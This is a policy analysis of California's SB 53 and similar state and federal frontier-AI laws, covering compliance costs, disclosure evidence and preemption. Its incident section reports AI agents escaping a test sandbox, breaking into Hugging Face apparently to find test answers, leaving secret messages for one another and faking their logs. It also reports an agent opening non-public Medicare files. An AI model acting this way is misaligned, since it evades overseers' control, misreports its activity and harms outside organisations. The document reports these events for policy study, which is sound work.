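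Very little of the estimate concerns frontier disclosure. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data was last updated on 10 July, so the count excludes SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law later that year. Its examples are about companies that use or sell AI tools, such as a consulting firm whose California and Texas offices cannot share a system because the two states' rules conflict. The frontier laws do not regulate that firm. A frontier developer can usually publish one framework for every state, and it does not have to change how its model works for each state.

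Frontier laws could still slow the wider economy if they delayed the models on which other companies build their products. CCIA does not estimate that effect, and its savings figure would be the same if SB 53 did not exist, so the figure is not evidence of what SB 53 costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. It supports at best a rough argument about the combined effect of all state AI laws.

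### Studies of other regulations

Economists have better evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, though not from laws like SB 53. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on several new duties at once, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. The paper uses administrative records on these companies and measures innovation by patents.

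Larger companies are generally more likely to innovate, but the share that did so fell sharply just below the 50-employee line. Companies in that range also responded less when demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. This is probably because growing past the line had become expensive, and a successful invention makes a company grow. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the regulation reduced innovation across the country by about 5.4 percent, roughly as much as a 2.5 percent tax on profits would have. Nearly all the loss was in incremental improvements rather than radical inventions.

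The study is good evidence that a threshold can discourage companies close to it. Far fewer companies are near the compute and revenue thresholds in the American laws, and the incentive to stay small is weaker. A company with $490 million in revenue that avoided growing to save $5 million in compliance costs would give up sales, and perhaps investors, worth much more. For a company just above the threshold with $100 million in profit, $5 million would equal 5 percent of profit, twice the French figure. But most of that cost is fixed, so its share of profit does not rise as the company grows. Unlike a tax on profits, which reduces the reward from every successful invention, a fixed cost matters mainly when a company decides whether to cross the threshold.

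The French method could be used to test whether SB 53's compute threshold discourages large training runs. If it does, an unusually large number of models should be trained with just under 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of compute are too rough to reveal such a cluster, so the test would need developers' own figures.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers estimated that, in the long run, the law would cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed,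 so releasing fewer apps leads to fewer successful ones, even if most of the lost apps would have failed.

GDPR's effect on small app developers is the strongest warning against extending AI rules to small developers. Hobbyists with free apps had to comply or take their apps down, and many decided that compliance was not worth the effort. The frontier laws exempt such developers, and no company would abandon a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train because it had to publish a report. GDPR also restricted how apps could use personal data, which many relied on for advertising income, whereas SB 53 does not restrict how developers make money.

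A before-and-after comparison like this one can also pick up other changes from about the same time, but the size and timing of the fall make it hard to believe that GDPR had no effect. The study has little bearing on OpenAI or Google. It would be much more relevant if a legislature lowered the compute threshold to cover small models, or if large developers passed their reporting duties on to thousands of business customers.

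### Development since SB 53 took effect

The public figures for 2026 show no sign of a large slowdown. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities gives the broadest measure. The best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, and by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The difference is too small to mean much, particularly since the two periods overlap.

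Companies also kept releasing models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Investment also rose. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion.

This evidence does not prove that SB 53 had no effect. Measuring its effect would require knowing what the companies would have done without it, and the law covers every large American developer, so there is no similar group to compare them with. If SB 53 had reduced planned spending by 1 percent, the four companies would have planned about $732 billion without it, rather than $725 billion. Nobody could detect that difference in a year when spending rose by $315 billion. The companies also expected the law and had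 contracted for many of their chips and data centres before it took effect. New York's and Illinois's duties do not begin until 2027, so the figures cannot reflect their full cost.

Companies leaving California would be weak evidence that disclosure duties were driving them away. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still be subject to SB 53, and the same is true of New York's law, according to The National Law Review. A company that leaves is more likely to want lower taxes, cheaper offices or cheaper electricity. A clearer sign would be a developer refusing to offer a model in California, because it would be giving up one of its largest markets.

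Developers attributed the most visible delays of 2026 to safety and security concerns rather than to the cost of compliance. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after more incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised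 scope in internal tests.

The companies described these as problems of controlling their models. SB 53 could still have made the pauses more likely, because a developer breaks the law if it trains without the safeguards its framework promises, and a company could leave that reason out of its public explanation.

The pauses also make it harder to compare 2026 with 2025. If development had slowed in the autumn, opponents of SB 53 could have blamed the law for delays that OpenAI would have chosen anyway. A better test would require internal records of when each model was ready and whether its release was waiting only for legal review. Companies have these records and could publish a summary, which would be more useful than a trade association's forecast.

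### An illustrative break-even calculation

Even without a good cost estimate, it is possible to work out how much good the laws would have to do to be worth a given cost. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose ten large developers each pay $5 million a year to comply, for a total of $50 million. The laws break even if they prevent at least that much expected damage. The required reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster is the cost divided by the damage the disaster would do:

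For a $1 billion disaster: $50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5 percentage points

For a $100 billion disaster: $50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.05 percentage points

Five percentage points is a large reduction to expect from a disclosure law, and an impossible one if the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is only 3 percent to begin with. The second requirement, a reduction of 0.05 points, is much easier to meet because it means preventing one very large disaster every 2,000 years on average. On these numbers, the case for the laws therefore depends mostly on very large disasters, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

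The calculation leaves out deaths and injuries unless they are given a dollar value. American regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess new safety rules. At that value, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would count as a $13 billion loss even if it destroyed no property, and the laws would break even if they cut its yearly probability by about 0.4 percentage points. Many people object to pricing lives this way, although leaving deaths out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

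It also leaves out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. The Penn Wharton forecast that CCIA used has AI adding about $660 billion a year to the economy by 2035. If the laws delayed that whole gain by one week, the country would lose roughly $12.7 billion ($660 billion ÷ 52) over the decade, or about $1.3 billion a year. That is some 25 times the assumed compliance cost. To break even, the laws would then have to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.05.

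It is extreme to assume that releasing a model a week late would delay the whole gain by a week, because most businesses take months or years to adopt a new model. A bank that is still testing the previous model loses nothing if the next one arrives a week late. But the assumption shows why opponents are right to care more about release dates than about legal fees. An estimate of the law's cost that counts only staff hours could leave out most of the harm to innovation, even if it is accurate about the paperwork.

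The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Published test results may help buyers choose safer models, and incident reports may help companies fix faults that would never have caused a disaster. Better evidence could also spare the industry a badly designed law later. Some of the costs fall on people outside the ten companies, including customers who pay higher prices and taxpayers who fund the state's enforcement staff. However, the $2 million a year for California's lawyers and analysts would change the result very little.

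The reduction in risk is the most uncertain number. It could be close to zero if all ten developers would have kept their promises anyway. But if the law makes one careless developer run a test that reveals a dangerous capability before release, the $50 million could be very well spent.

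## Whether published plans and incident reports change what developers do

The value of the state laws depends mostly on how much they reduce the chance of a disaster, which nobody has measured. The available evidence is indirect and comes from SB 53's first year, which shows how developers and officials behave under the law, and from decades of economic research on older disclosure laws in other industries.

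### SB 53's first year

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety plans before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the existence of their plans is poor evidence that the law changed anything. The law does not require the state to list the companies covered or to confirm that each has published a plan. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

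It can also be hard to tell which promises are binding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it revised that policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If only the compliance framework is binding, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change.

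The Future of Life Institute rates nine AI companies twice a year. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check its conclusion against the companies' public policies. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework openly, so at best the law made these changes easier to see.

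Reviewers of SB 53 have complained that it asks for too little detail. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with a set of principles for AI regulation and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California had to make.

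The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where developers and the public can file incident reports confidentially, but it does not give the number of reports received. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether no serious incidents occurred or whether some occurred that fell outside the law's definition.

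There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 yet. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But he was then pursuing a case about sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, which SB 53 does not cover. He has since announced an investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face. ARI had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The two best-known leads fit that prediction, since one came from a watchdog group and the other from the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

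### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. In a complaint, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that this rating triggered a promise to add safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, which would break SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework.

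OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but the company also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

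The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any confusing wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public official finding for or against OpenAI since.

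A court would have to decide what the framework required. Ambiguity might help OpenAI, although SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow a framework. The court might also have to decide whether SB 53 covers this model, because the duty applies to models above the compute threshold and OpenAI does not usually publish its training compute.

The complaint is the best example so far of a published plan working as supporters hoped. Within about a week of the release, a small outside group had compared OpenAI's promise with its safety report and made a specific accusation that a regulator could test. But there is no sign that the law changed the release, and OpenAI responded only by explaining its wording.

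### The incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting duty

SB 53 requires developers to report only one kind of incident that does no harm. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, and this must have happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

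Nobody was reported hurt, so the categories that require harm do not apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception category that month and found each part of it debatable. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. KQED overstates the exclusion when it says that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

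Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. The break-in arguably met it, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The counterargument is that the definition also requires a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and stealing test answers falls far short of that.

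At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board, and some 700 joined the attack. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything that was public when Arnold and Llerena wrote, and they weaken the state's answer. It is therefore still uncertain whether the break-in was reportable, mainly because of the catastrophic risk requirement.

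The other case took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On the known facts, SB 53 clearly did not require a report. Opening files does not in itself kill or injure anyone, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, which could have missed the event for weeks without anyone hiding it.

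| | Medicare portal, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Known death or injury | None | None |
| Evidence that agents deceived OpenAI | None public | Secret messages and faked logs |
| Materially higher catastrophic risk | Hard to argue | Disputed |
| Reportable under SB 53 | Clearly not | Uncertain; the state said no |
| 15-day deadline, if it had applied | Between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when OpenAI learned of it | 5 August, counting from OpenAI's announcement |

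If the Medicare incident had been reportable, OpenAI's notice of 10 September would have come within SB 53's 15-day deadline only if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. The notice would have missed the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027 even if OpenAI had discovered the incident on the last day of August. OpenAI also sent the notice to Australia, whereas SB 53 requires developers to report to California and does not require them to notify the organisation whose files a model has opened.

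California would have learned very little from a report in any case. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. The public probably learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than the state would have learned from the required report.

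Voluntary disclosure also has limits. OpenAI let the METR and Redwood investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The Medicare incident took place eight days before that period began. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI made its announcement only after Hugging Face had gone public. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes from test environments. Meta later did so too, but the lack of disclosures from other developers doesn't show that they had no escapes.

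The European rules fit these events better. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to stay silent. Wiener told Mission Local that he thinks SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. New York's original RAISE Act might have covered it too, because it could apply even when no one was hurt.

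A narrow definition keeps officials from receiving too many trivial reports, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the break-in was not trivial. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a brief, low-cost report could cover a wider range of events, with more demanding disclosures required only for the narrow categories. They also suggest slower deadlines for events that need no emergency response.

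OpenAI has come to a similar view. On 21 August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in, and it would fit the Medicare incident if the agent got around a security control. OpenAI may have had mixed motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says the rules could burden smaller rivals and still be necessary.

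Officials elsewhere acted without a frontier AI law. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote on 4 August that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Even officials investigating the incident had an imperfect understanding of it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the agents came from an internal test.

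### What the laws reveal about models inside the company

Often only a developer's staff can use its most capable model. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. If ten companies each file every three months, the office would have received about 30 summaries, none of them public, by the end of September 2026.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 also does not specify what a summary must contain. They are mainly concerned with models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as writing training code, generating training data or maintaining its computer systems. A faulty or compromised model doing such work could insert weaknesses into software or corrupt the data used to train its successor. They propose disclosures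 in four areas.

| Area | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; the share of internal computing that these models use |
| Usage | Whether models work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place; whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors |
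| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; what the company does when it sees worrying behaviour |

These answers would make a summary much more useful because they would describe specific changes, such as models now running for days without supervision when three months earlier they ran for hours. A statement that "internal risk remains low" gives the state nothing to check. Some answers are sensitive, since the share of computing spent on internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a sharp increase could push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general descriptions and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. To limit the work, they suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

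Supporters of disclosure argue mostly from what the information would make possible, and cannot show that disclosure has made developers' internal use of AI safer. In their best example, Anthropic went beyond disclosure and gave a METR researcher access to some of its internal monitoring and security systems. He spent three weeks attacking them and found several new weaknesses, which a written summary might not have revealed.

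It is also unclear whether SB 53's summaries would have covered the risk of the July break-in before it happened, because the act does not define "internal use" and OpenAI could argue that a model taking a test is not in use. The definition in Charnock and colleagues' proposal has a similar gap, since it covers models that help run evaluations more clearly than models being evaluated.

SB 53 requires a company to send a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments rewards companies for skipping them or doing them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk, and to follow that framework.

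Officials may also be unable to share the internal summaries they receive. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. They are probably the state's best chance of an early warning, and the federal government is best placed to act on a warning that concerns national security.

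### What happened when other industries had to disclose

The most famous success of disclosure is the restaurant hygiene grade. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began converting inspection scores into letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. They concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall in admissions.

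The finding about illness has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and a separate set of reported illnesses. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so admissions there were bound to fall afterwards. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The grades may still have changed what restaurants and diners did, but they are no longer good evidence that disclosure prevents illness.

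The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer comparison, because the people at risk are often a factory's neighbours rather than its customers. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Factories above certain size limits must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site. Reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

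Investors seem to be part of the reason companies cut their emissions after the US Toxics Release Inventory made them public. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Publication plausibly changed these companies' behaviour because investors reacted to it, even though they were not the people in danger.

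But the reports overstated the fall in pollution. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the reporting limits and no longer having to report their remaining pollution. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show matching reductions. Other environmental rules also became stricter in the same years, so we cannot credit the inventory with the whole improvement.

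Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people don't read it. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simpler forms help less than reformers expect, because the decisions remain complicated and people have to divide their attention among many disclosures.

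Their main target is disclosure meant to help ordinary people choose a mortgage, a medical treatment or a phone contract. The readers of a safety framework are instead regulators, researchers, journalists, business customers and rival developers. The Midas Project read OpenAI's documents closely, so the complaint that nobody reads disclosures has less force here. Their argument about legislatures applies more directly to AI. They think legislatures like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, and that passing it lets lawmakers put off rules that would work better. The history of SB 53 is consistent with that, since California gave up the release limits in SB 1047 and settled for disclosure.

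### Which conditions the AI laws meet

Hygiene grades and the toxics inventory had some effect on behaviour because people could compare companies and somebody with influence over each company cared about the result. The problems with the inventory's data show why someone also has to check whether the information is true.

| Disclosure | Can readers compare companies? | Who can act on it? | Who checks it? |
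|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Yes, by letter | Diners | County inspectors set the grade |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, by amount of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, regulators | Companies report their own figures, with limited outside checks |
| SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports | Partly, because topics match but tests do not | The attorney general, investors, business customers | Nobody routinely |
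| SB 53 incident reports | No, because the public sees only anonymised totals | State officials | The state reviews what companies send |
| Illinois frameworks and transparency reports, from 2028 | Partly | As in California | An independent auditor every year |

The laws do little to help people compare developers. Two AI developers can both call a model's cyber risk "high" and mean different things, whereas factories report lead emissions in the same unit. A common set of tests would help, although developers might then train their models to do well on those tests. The public will not be able to compare developers' incident records, because California's annual summary cannot name companies.

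The laws do better at reaching people who can act, though mostly through public disclosures. The July break-in led to a legislative hearing within a month, a state investigation, the letter from 15 states and a request from OpenAI for stricter rules. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. This is good evidence that information about AI incidents can get people with power to act. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because the information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and journalists, and the state's position was that the law did not require a report.

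Investors are less likely to react badly to AI developers' disclosures than they were to factories' pollution reports. They reacted to the toxics inventory partly because large emissions were a sign of future clean-up costs and lawsuits. A report that a new model is unusually good at hacking may be a sign of future liability too, but it also shows how capable the model is, so investors could take it as good news.

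California's law is weakest at checking whether what companies publish is true, because outside investigators see only what a company agrees to show them. The Midas Project, for example, could not examine the internal tests behind OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor with the access that Illinois will require from 2028 could have examined them, but would still have had to interpret an ambiguous promise that OpenAI wrote.

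## Whether one federal law should replace the state laws

Of the three states, only Illinois will require an independent audit. Some people see this requirement as a state trying out a useful idea, and others see it as one more rule for companies to track. Most of the largest AI companies now accept some duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, but many of them object to the prospect of fifty different versions of it and want Congress to pass a single law that overrides state laws.

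When a federal law overrides state laws, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can bar all state regulation of a subject, or it can choose floor preemption, which overrides weaker state laws but keeps more protective ones. For example, a state can require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage, but it cannot let them pay less.

### The case for a single rulebook

Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, made the industry's case at a debate in Washington on 1 December. He warned that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules apply, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He also said that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most, and that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. He said he wanted a harmonised national approach and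 that preemption was not a goal in itself.

Another argument for a national law is democratic. A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state's rules can shape what it does everywhere, and voters in Ohio have no say in what California's legislature decides. The Trump administration also says that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This argument is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most AI issues. An engineered virus would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and classified knowledge of weapons that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

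### The case for leaving room for the states

Opponents of preemption reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed HB 286, told the same audience that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. The federal bills already draw on the states' work. Their definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk come almost word for word from the state laws, and the main House bill has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois and an annual audit much like Illinois's.

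However, the three state laws are similar, so comparing them can teach only a limited amount. Two have not taken effect, and the most interesting difference, the Illinois audit, will produce no results before 2028. A preemptive federal law passed now would end the comparison before anyone could learn from it.

Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He argued that courts could then resolve any remaining conflicts under ordinary legal principles, and Congress would not need a broad ban on state laws.

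### What a developer must do differently in each state

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because obeying one does not require a frontier developer to break another. The table shows how much of its compliance work a large developer can reuse across the three states.

| Task | Can one version serve all three states? | What the developer must still do separately |
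|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes, if it is as detailed as New York requires | Check small differences in wording |
| Transparency report | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Incident report | Yes, if it files within 72 hours | Send the report to four offices |
| Summaries of internal risk | Probably | File with three agencies |
| Registration | No | Register in New York every two years and in Illinois every year, and pay fees |
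| Whistleblower channel | Largely | Check Illinois's rules against California's |
| Independent audit | Only Illinois requires one | Hire an auditor from 2028 |

Most of the extra work is duplicate filing. A developer that reports on internal risk every quarter files 12 summaries a year with the three states, where a single national regulator would receive four. Suppose each of the eight extra filings takes ten hours, at the $395 an hour used earlier for a contractor:

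8 × 10 × $395 = $31,600 a year

If all fifty states required the same summary, the developer would have to make 196 extra filings, which would cost about $774,000 a year. That is wasteful, but a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. The cost would rise much faster if states required different information, because the developer would have to run new tests or keep separate records for each state.

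The current laws could develop in that direction. New York's DIGIT office can add reporting requirements by rule. One state might lower its compute threshold while another switched to a test based on research spending. A company could still comply by meeting the strictest rule on each point, but it would need lawyers to identify those rules. The industry's argument is therefore weak when applied to the three laws as they stand, but more persuasive as a prediction of how state laws might change.

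Schruers's best example of a true conflict between state laws concerns age verification, a different area of law. Some states require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so. The main House bill on frontier AI would not resolve this conflict, because it expressly lets states keep their own age-verification rules.

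### The constitutional limit on state laws

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have long held that this also limits the laws states can pass. Under this principle, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, a state generally may not favour its own businesses over those from elsewhere. Courts can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

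SB 53 would be difficult to defeat on the ground that it burdens interstate commerce. The act treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to rely on the size of the burden. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The court refused to strike down a state law merely because it changed how companies did business elsewhere. If compliance with SB 53 costs a large developer a few million dollars a year, that burden looks modest beside the pork industry's. A state law that made developers redesign their models for the whole country would be more vulnerable.

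AI's interstate nature is a good reason for Congress to have the power to set one standard, but it does not take away the states' power to legislate before Congress acts.

### From the moratorium to the June draft

*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz led an effort in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. The proposal would have set no national safety standard in return, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a preemptive law that included one.

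President Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new statute. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws that the department considered onerous, and denied states with such laws some of the money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion programme to expand broadband.

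A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC raised this objection to each of the administration's moves. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

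xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broader law than the frontier statutes, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before a judge could rule. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have encouraged Colorado to replace the law. If so, federal pressure can weaken a state law even when the legal basis for that pressure is doubtful.

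In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would have kept their general laws protecting consumers and children, their zoning rules, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly. Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption of state laws with protections for children, creative work and conservative speech.

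Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different bargain in the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft of 4 June. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how developers build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

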